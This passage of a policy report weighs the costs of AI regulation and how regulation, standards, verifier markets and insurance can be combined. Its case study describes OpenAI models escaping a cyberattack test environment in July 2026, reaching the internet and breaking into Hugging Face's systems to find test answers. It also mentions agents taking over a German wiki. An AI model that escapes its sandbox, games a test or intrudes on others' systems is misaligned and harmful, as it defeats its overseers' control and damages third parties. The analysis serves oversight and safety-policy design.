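The EU's rules for high-risk systems affect many more companies than its rules for frontier models. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) puts the cost to providers at €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification, if harmonised standards are available.

To estimate the effect of missing standards, the Commission surveyed companies that had promised to comply early with parts of the Act, and received 44 responses. A fifth of respondents expected their costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, and 27% expected 20–50%. The rest gave no figure. The Commission calculated an average increase of 34%, from which it estimated that delaying the rules would save €68 million to €204 million a year.

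That average appears to count the 40% who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 57% and the savings to between roughly €110 million and €340 million. Either way, the estimate is based on a few dozen companies' expectations about rules that hadn't yet taken effect, and companies that wanted a delay had a reason to expect high costs.

Estimates for a single company vary even more. Niestadt reports that the Commission originally expected costs of at most €10,000, but later accepted that several of its estimates could be too low. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems and up to 17% of development costs. A quality management system could account for much of this gap, since The Future Society reports a Commission figure of about €330,000 for setting one up. A medical device manufacturer that already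 has such a system would pay much less than a start-up building its first product.

Fixed compliance costs are the clearest disadvantage for newcomers. The €360,000 that The Future Society allows for documents and quality management is 0.02% of a €2 billion project but would be 18% of a €2 million one.

### French firms with 49 employees

The best evidence that regulation can reduce innovation comes from French labour law. Once a firm has 50 employees, it must create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, set up a health and safety committee, and meet several other requirements. A firm with 48 employees therefore has less reason to invent something that would make it grow.

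Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of firms that innovated fell sharply just below the 50-employee threshold. Those firms might have differed from others in some other way, so they also studied how firms responded when foreign demand for their exports grew. Firms generally innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

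They then used a model of the economy to estimate the total effect. The rules worked like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduced innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss came from larger firms, which innovated less because the rules cost them more as they grew. Only patents for minor improvements fell, because a firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway has a reason to try for something big enough to take it well past 50 employees.

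The 5.7% figure depends more on the economic model than the drop below the threshold does, and labour rules differ from safety rules. Revenue thresholds would probably distort frontier AI less. A French firm may gain little from hiring its fiftieth employee, but a developer wouldn't give up growth from $400 million to $800 million in revenue to avoid a few million dollars in compliance costs. It might more easily avoid a computing threshold by stopping a training run at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, if the last 10% added little to the model's abilities.

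### What privacy law did to new apps

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, shows that a rule with a small average cost can have a large effect on newcomers.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used records from a global cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data than the American firms. The researchers estimated that the law had raised the cost of data by 22%. Because data is a small part of most firms' spending, total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, or about €18 billion a year across the European industries they studied. The cost of data rose less for larger firms. The study didn't measure innovation.

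Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. About a third of existing apps left when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47%. Some of the missing apps would have been used, since the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*.

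The GDPR covers any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever its developer is, so Janßen and colleagues had trouble finding unaffected apps to compare. Other changes in Google's store around the same time could explain part of the fall. The researchers' survey of 650 German developers gives more direct evidence that the law was responsible. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

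The two studies are compatible, because a legal bill that is trivial for an average firm may be more than a small app would ever earn. Companies that train frontier models, by contrast, can afford legal advice. The GDPR is therefore a better guide to what would happen if safety rules reached the thousands of small companies that build on frontier models.

Compliance checks may cost developers less than following the rules does. Random safety inspections in California had no detectable effect on companies' sales or survival, but they enforced rules the companies already had to follow.

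### Where to set the threshold

California and New York protect small companies by excluding them from their frontier AI laws. The two laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that New York's law doesn't cover a company that only uses or builds on someone else's model. Such a company might still pay indirectly if the model's developer raised its prices.

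A revenue threshold can miss a well-funded developer that has no revenue. New York's original bill applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, that would have included developers with no revenue, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. The final law uses a revenue threshold instead, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap because a developer needs an IVO only if it passes both a revenue and a spending threshold.

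Covering developers that pass either threshold would be better. A start-up that spends $1 billion on training isn't small for this purpose, and The Future Society's €1.4 million would be a tiny part of its budget.

CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, questions whether computing power is a sufficient or even a necessary sign of how risky a model is. Lowering the threshold to cover dangerous models that use less computing power could also cover many harmless ones.

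Simplifying paperwork for smaller firms reduces their costs much less than exempting them would. The Commission estimated that extending simplified documentation to about 1,250 medium-sized companies would save each of them €2,000.

### One rule and one audit

A single national law would probably save frontier AI developers only a modest amount at present, although developers often argue that it would spare them the cost of following 50 different ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the leading state bills share core priorities with each other and with international approaches. A developer can write one safety framework, follow the shortest reporting deadline everywhere, and reuse most of its documents. The case for a national law would become stronger if states began to require different tests or impose conflicting duties.

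Centralising enforcement also saves some public money. The Commission calculated that its AI Office could supervise certain AI systems built on general-purpose models with 55 staff, while national authorities would need at least 117. That would save about €3.7 million a year. The benefit to companies could be larger, because they would deal with one authority instead of as many as 27, but the Commission gives no figure for it.

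Authorities could also accept each other's audits, as several countries do for medical devices. If three authorities each required an outside evaluation at The Future Society's highest price, sharing one evaluation would save a developer about €820,000. Fewer audits would also give fewer outsiders access to an unreleased model, which would reduce the risk of theft. But if the shared auditor missed a danger, all three authorities would miss it.

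### Are regulatory markets cheaper?

Supporters of regulatory markets expect competition to make verifiers charge less and find cheaper ways for developers to be safe. Nobody has yet tested either claim for frontier AI, because no such market exists.

Lower fees are not necessarily good news, as Gujarat's underpaid auditors showed.

Having several verifiers also duplicates fixed costs. Suppose a verifier needs $15 million a year for expert staff and secure facilities, regardless of how many customers it has, and each assessment costs another $5 million. A single testing body could assess five developers for $40 million. Three competing firms would need $70 million, so competition would have to cut their costs by 43% to match it. The government would also have to pay people to supervise the firms. With 500 customers, the duplicated $30 million would hardly matter, so a market makes more sense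 for ordinary business uses of AI.

Faster safety tests could be worth much more to developers than lower fees. If one verifier developed a test that took a week instead of a month, its customers might release their models three weeks earlier. For a model with sales of $4 billion a year, that is about $230 million in sales. A public laboratory could develop the same test, but it wouldn't lose customers if it didn't. This is the best economic argument for regulatory markets, but it applies only where developers have to wait for the result before release, which the July text of the FRONTIER Act doesn't generally require.

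### When missing rules or insurance slow adoption

Too little regulation can also do harm. CSIS compares AI with Iran's oil exports in 2012, when sanctions cut off the liability insurance that nearly all major oil ports require of tankers. Tankers could no longer unload Iranian oil at those ports, so exports fell sharply.

The ports required that insurance, as lenders required terrorism cover after 2001. Few customers or lenders seem to require AI insurance yet, which may be why business use has kept growing while insurers write exclusions for AI. If hospitals or banks began requiring it of suppliers, a small AI company without cover could lose those customers, while a very large one might persuade them to accept its own assets instead. CSIS also reports that China's government has announced measures to make AI insurance for businesses more available and affordable, to speed up adoption.

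Some people argue that safety rules create demand because customers trust regulated products. Niestadt cites scholars who expect the AI Act to increase public trust and give companies the legal clarity to innovate with more confidence. Niestadt also cites others who expect the Act's obligations to slow innovation. These are mostly predictions, because many of the Act's rules have yet to take effect. Any extra demand would probably come mainly from rules that protect customers.

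Privacy law has a longer record, but the evidence of its benefits is weaker than the evidence of its costs. The Commission cites a Cisco survey in which 96% of respondents said the benefits of investing in privacy outweighed the costs, but the respondents were security and privacy professionals, whose jobs depend on that investment. France's data protection authority, which enforces the GDPR, estimated that the law had prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion in losses by encouraging better cybersecurity. The authority considers this a small part of the law's cybersecurity benefits, and the figure doesn't include the value of privacy itself.

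Companies' complaints support the narrower claim that clear rules are cheaper to follow than vague ones. When the Commission asked AI developers what made the Act hard to implement, they most often cited the lack of standards and guidance, followed by uncertainty about which rules applied to them. In a separate consultation, respondents of all kinds asked for targeted changes and opposed a major overhaul.

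## How the frameworks can be combined, with one real incident as a test

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, the platform that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI (2026), they were looking for the answers to the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such tasks, to measure the most they could do.

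### Who found out, and what the authorities did

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July. The company had detected the intrusion itself, contained it and reported it to law enforcement. The intruder had reached some internal data and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models. Its staff knew an AI agent was responsible but couldn't tell which model it used. OpenAI publicly identified its own models on 21 July.

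OpenAI says its security team noticed the unusual activity internally. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters sources who said OpenAI didn't know what had happened until after the attack. The timing matters because a developer can stop an escape only if it notices in time.

Anthropic took much longer to notice its own incidents. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Andrew Freedman and Gillian Hadfield (2026) recount that Anthropic found them only when it searched its records after OpenAI's announcement, months after a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman runs Fathom, the nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs. He and Hadfield argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is truer of Anthropic than of OpenAI,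 since Hugging Face had already published its account when OpenAI came forward.

There is no sign that any authority knew early enough to intervene. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the incident, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026). But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, after the attack, and it sent formal requests for information later that month.

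In the United States, a coalition of about 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its records (Knowles, 2026, *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*). The states also demanded that OpenAI stop such tests until it could show it was able to control them. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer-protection laws (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

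OpenAI imposed the most restrictive measures on itself. It deactivated the prototype, tightened its controls, and hired outside experts to review the incident. In August it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Alabama launches probe into OpenAI after agent hacks tech company during testing*.

The EU's duty to report serious incidents applied partly by luck, because one of the models involved was already on the market. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that the Act's duties begin only when a developer puts a model on the market, which leaves a gap for unreleased models. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association for small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had to secure it and report serious incidents.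 If the prototype had escaped alone, it would have been much less clear whether the reporting duty applied.

OpenAI has also reported other incidents unevenly. It filed a report about agents that had taken over a disused German wiki in the spring, but the Commission wouldn't say when it received the report (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, by the time a Commission spokesperson spoke to the press. The Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

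### What each framework would have done

The table assumes that each framework existed in July 2026 and worked as its designers intend.

| Framework | Before the test | During the attack | Afterwards | Information it would have lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government regulation | Set rules for dangerous internal tests and inspect the test environment | Order a halt, if someone told the agency in time | Demand records, fine the developer, require changes | Notice that the test was happening or had gone wrong |
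| Technical standards | Specify isolation, monitoring and a quick way to shut models down | Nothing beyond the alarms it had specified | Revise the specification | The weaknesses that the models would find |
| Regulatory market | Try to break the isolation; read the records of earlier tests | Little, unless its staff were watching | Investigate, and withdraw an earlier favourable finding | Tests that the developer hadn't mentioned |
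| Liability insurance | Make isolation a condition of cover | Nothing | Pay valid claims and raise the premium | Past losses from similar tests; changes since it sold the policy |

A law that required approval only before release would not have applied to the prototype. Only a rule that covered internal testing could have prevented this incident.

Checking for isolation might not have been enough either. OpenAI described its test environment as highly isolated, and an auditor with a checklist could have agreed. A private regulator that hired skilled attackers to try to break out of the environment would have had a better chance of finding a problem, though they too might have missed the weakness the models found, which OpenAI hadn't known about. A private regulator would probably have been most useful for Anthropic's incidents, because the evidence was in the company's records for months.

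If Hugging Face's losses came to $20 million and OpenAI's insurance policy had a $50 million deductible, the insurer would have paid nothing. It would still have learned that OpenAI's containment was weak, and could have demanded improvements before renewing the policy.

None of these outsiders would have been much help once the attack began. The models escaped some time between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face had announced the intrusion by the 16th. Even under the 72-hour reporting deadline in Illinois's law, the whole attack could have finished before an agency heard of it. Outsiders could have helped mainly by making OpenAI install alarms and a shutdown procedure beforehand and checking that they worked.

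An independent investigator would also have helped after the incident. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the European think tank cep, points to aviation, where independent accident investigations cover test flights as well as ordinary ones. OpenAI engaged two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings. But OpenAI chose them itself, and a developer with more to hide could have decided against any outside assessment.

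### A shared standard for auditors, insurers and courts

After an incident like this, an agency might write rules on containment, an auditor might devise its own tests, and an insurer might send a questionnaire. A shared standard could replace much of this duplicated work by specifying how a developer must isolate a dangerous test, who must watch it and how quickly they must be able to stop it. The auditor would check these points, the insurer would ask for the auditor's report, and a court could treat a serious departure from the standard as evidence of negligence.

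American fire safety already works in roughly this way. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896 to write safety codes. CSIS explains that these codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them, but that most governments do so because insurers assess how strictly each community enforces them and set prices accordingly. This pricing also gives communities a reason to enforce the codes.

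CSIS wants CAISI and the rest of NIST to bring together the groups that are writing AI risk standards, get them to agree on definitions and tests, and publish a common reference. The people who wrote fire codes could learn from every fire whether a precaution had worked. AI standards lack that advantage, so a containment standard would depend much more on reports of near misses.

### Insurers that rely on verifiers

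An insurer could leave the technical inspection to a licensed verifier and use the result to set its premium. AIUC already does something similar for AI agents by requiring certification under its own standard before insuring them. The speech-software company ElevenLabs became a policyholder in February 2026.

CSIS uses this combination to answer Weil, who wants insurers to replace IVOs. It argues that an insurer that relies on an IVO's report still has its own money at stake, so the IVO adds to the insurer's scrutiny. It also says IVOs differ from the rating agencies that failed before 2008 because a public authority would license IVOs, whereas nobody supervised the agencies. This comparison is too generous to IVOs, because the Securities and Exchange Commission did supervise the agencies, though with limited powers.

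The arrangement would be stronger if the insurer chose the verifier. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would have to pay for the resulting accidents, at least up to the policy limit. If the limit were $50 million and an accident could cause $10 billion in damage, the insurer would bear at most 0.5% of that loss, so someone other than the insurer would still need to check the verifier's work on catastrophic risks.

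### An agency that re-checks private work

The government could repeat some of the verifiers' tests and keep the power to stop a model. The July text of the FRONTIER Act allows both.

Re-checks would directly catch few of the weaknesses that verifiers miss. Suppose a verifier misses 30% of serious weaknesses, and the agency repeats a random fifth of its assessments with the same level of skill. The agency would catch 14% of the weaknesses the verifier missed, so about 26% of all serious weaknesses would still escape both. Re-checks work mainly by making verifiers more careful, as they seem to have done in Gujarat. The agency could do better by concentrating on the most dangerous tests and on developers with recent incidents.

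The power to stop a model should stay with the government, because a verifier that shut down its own customer would lose income and might face a lawsuit. A verifier can warn the agency, and the agency can give reasons for an order and defend it in court. In August 2026, the states could only demand that OpenAI stop its tests. An agency with emergency powers could have ordered OpenAI to stop and checked its new controls before allowing the tests to restart.

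### CSIS's package

CSIS, in a project that Fathom sponsored, combines verifiers, standards and government support for insurance. Its four recommendations are:

- **An incident database at NIST.** Companies could report ordinary failures voluntarily and anonymously. A new law would make them report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
- **A working group of state insurance commissioners and federal agencies.** It would recommend limits on AI exclusions, map what businesses can't insure, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London began requiring similar declarations about cyberattacks in 2020.
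- **A federal backstop for catastrophic losses.** Private insurance would pay first, then a pool that the industry funds, and the government last.
- **Licensed verifiers and common standards.** These would give insurers reliable information about their customers.

CSIS would build the database first, because insurers need loss data to set prices and Congress needs it to design the backstop. The database would be modeled on an aviation reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send that system tens of thousands of reports a year. NASA removes names from the reports and gives the people who submit them limited protection from penalties.

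For the backstop, CSIS uses figures from Trout and colleagues, who suggest about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Even a $30 billion pool would cover only 3% of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and the government would have to decide how much of the rest to pay. CSIS also wants the law to define a qualifying disaster in advance, and cites the drug company Merck as a warning. Merck's insurers argued that a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war and therefore not covered, and the dispute over about $1.4 billion lasted until a settlement in January 2024.

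CSIS cites the insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will grow. CSIS replies that better information would help this market arrive sooner, and that a backstop would cost nothing if nobody ever needed it. The claim about cost is doubtful, because a backstop creates moral hazard even if the government never pays.

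A full report on the July Hugging Face attack could have taught attackers a lot. CSIS says AI incident reports mostly avoid the security problems of cyber reports, because attackers learn nothing useful from a story about an invented medical code, but a database that included frontier incidents would need a confidential section and a delay before publication.

It would also have to decide how much protection to give developers that report. If every disclosure led to a subpoena, developers might stop looking for problems, but complete protection would let a reckless developer escape punishment by confessing. Aviation rules exclude accidents and crimes from the protection. A similar rule for AI could protect reports of near misses while leaving OpenAI responsible for an attack that harmed someone else.

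The package is mainly meant to help businesses buy insurance, so it would do less for frontier safety than its breadth suggests. The verifiers and the severe-incident reports would be the most useful parts, provided both covered a developer's internal tests.

### From persuasion to shutdown

A combined system also needs a way to decide which penalty to use. In Ayres and Braithwaite's responsive regulation, an agency starts mildly and escalates if a company won't cooperate. The agency's options form a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base because it is used most. Above it are warning letters, civil fines, criminal penalties and suspension of a licence, with permanent loss of the licence at the top. When a company starts to cooperate, the agency moves back down.

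Starting with persuasion also helps protect goodwill. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini describe day-care centres in Israel that began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they felt they were paying for the extra time. An AI developer might similarly treat a small fine as the price of ignoring a rule.

In *Smart Regulation* (1998), Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky add that other companies and private groups can apply some of the pressure, so the government doesn't have to take every step. The table lists the tools for frontier AI roughly from mild to severe.

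| Step | Example | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Guidance, a voluntary standard or a private recommendation | Agency, standards body, private regulator or insurer |
| Publicity | A public report on weak safeguards | Agency or private regulator |
| Higher cost | A larger premium or deductible | Insurer |
| Formal demand | A subpoena or a request for information | Agency or state attorney general |
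| Money penalty | A fine or damages | Agency or court |
| Exclusion | Refusal of a certificate or of insurance | Certifier, private regulator or insurer, with much more force if the law requires their approval |
| Shutdown | An order to stop a test or withdraw a model | Government |

Private frameworks are most useful for moderately serious problems. A government that can only send a letter or ban a model may do nothing about these, because a letter is too weak and a ban is too severe. A higher insurance premium or a critical public report gives the developer a reason to act sooner.

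The response to the July incident partly followed the theory. The AI Office moved from voluntary documents to formal requests, and by December was reportedly preparing an investigation. The American states went from a letter to a subpoena within a month. But a developer can train and release new models in those five months, so an agency that always starts with the mildest step may still be asking about the last model when the next one causes trouble.

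Starting gently is also dangerous if the first violation could be a catastrophe, so an agency could match its first step to the danger. It might begin with advice if a developer files a report late, but with an order to halt if a model has just escaped. The theory still helps after such an order, since the agency can relax its controls as the developer proves that it has fixed the problem.

### When a safe harbour weakens insurance

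Combining frameworks can also weaken them. Insurers care about safety because they expect to pay claims, so a safe harbour that reduces claims also gives insurers less reason to care about safety.

Suppose an insurer expects to pay $40 million a year in claims for a developer's accidents. A $5 million safeguard would halve that amount, saving the insurer $20 million, so the insurer would require it. If a safe harbour blocked 90% of the claims, the insurer would expect to pay only $4 million, and the safeguard would save it $2 million. Requiring the safeguard would no longer make financial sense, although it would prevent just as much harm.

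Ohio's House Bill 628, which was still in committee in early August 2026, shows how broad this protection could be. The bill would presume that a verified developer wasn't liable for the kinds of harm the IVO had checked. To overcome the presumption, victims would need clear and convincing evidence that the developer had committed intentional misconduct, misled the IVO or hidden a serious risk it discovered later. CSIS calls the bill the model for a mature IVO law. But CSIS's answer to Weil relies on insurers having money at stake, and the bill would greatly reduce how much they could lose.

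Supporters can reply that few developers would join a voluntary scheme without a reward, and that checking a developer may improve safety even if it reduces the developer's liability. This is a reasonable defence of some reward, but a smaller one might be enough. Connecticut's pilot, signed into law in June, lets a verified developer use the result as evidence without blocking the victim's claim. California's insurance commissioner could encourage insurers to offer verified companies lower premiums, as CSIS suggests, which would reward safety without taking anything from victims.

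A legislature could also limit the safe harbour to damages above the amount of insurance it requires. With $2 billion of compulsory cover, the insurer would still face claims up to $2 billion, and the safe harbour would protect only the developer's own assets beyond that. But a very rich developer might have hundreds of billions of dollars in assets, so this would suit a small developer better. If verification is compulsory, the developer doesn't need a safe harbour as a reward for joining.

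### When private schemes crowd out public rules

A private scheme can reduce the demand for public regulation even if it achieves little. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials for *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). Modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less likely to seek stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The White House Accord could have a similar effect, since most of the leading American developers have signed it. However, the experiments measured people's preferences, which a serious accident could quickly change.

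Private schemes can also draw staff away from an agency. If verifiers pay twice as much as the government, the experts who would have re-checked the verifiers' work may join them instead. A law that creates private checks can also directly displace public rules, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act might do to state laws.

A voluntary scheme can also help governments write compulsory rules. Insurers' fire codes gave governments a tested text to adopt, and a voluntary AI scheme could do the same by showing which checks are practical. Legislators can make this more likely by giving a private scheme an end date and deciding in advance what evidence would justify a compulsory one. Connecticut's pilot partly does this by including an evaluation.

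### When every checker uses the same standard

Several checks provide much less protection if they share a blind spot. Suppose an auditor, an insurer and an agency each have a 20% chance of missing a danger. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. Now suppose they rely on one standard, and there is a 10% chance that the standard leaves the danger out. If none of them looks beyond it, the chance that all three miss the danger rises to

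0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 10.7%

This is about 13 times as high, even though each checker seems to be doing its job. A standard covering only released models would have had this effect in July 2026, because nobody using it would have examined the prototype's test environment.

Letting each private regulator choose its own methods would reduce this risk, and that freedom is an advantage of regulatory markets. But it would also make the regulators' results harder to compare and bring back some of the duplicated work that a shared standard removes.

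A better compromise is to give all checkers the same definitions and minimum set of tests, and require each to spend part of its time looking for dangers these don't cover. The government could add secret tests and change them often. Courts could keep following *The T.J. Hooper*, so that a developer that met the standard could still be liable for ignoring a danger it should have recognised.
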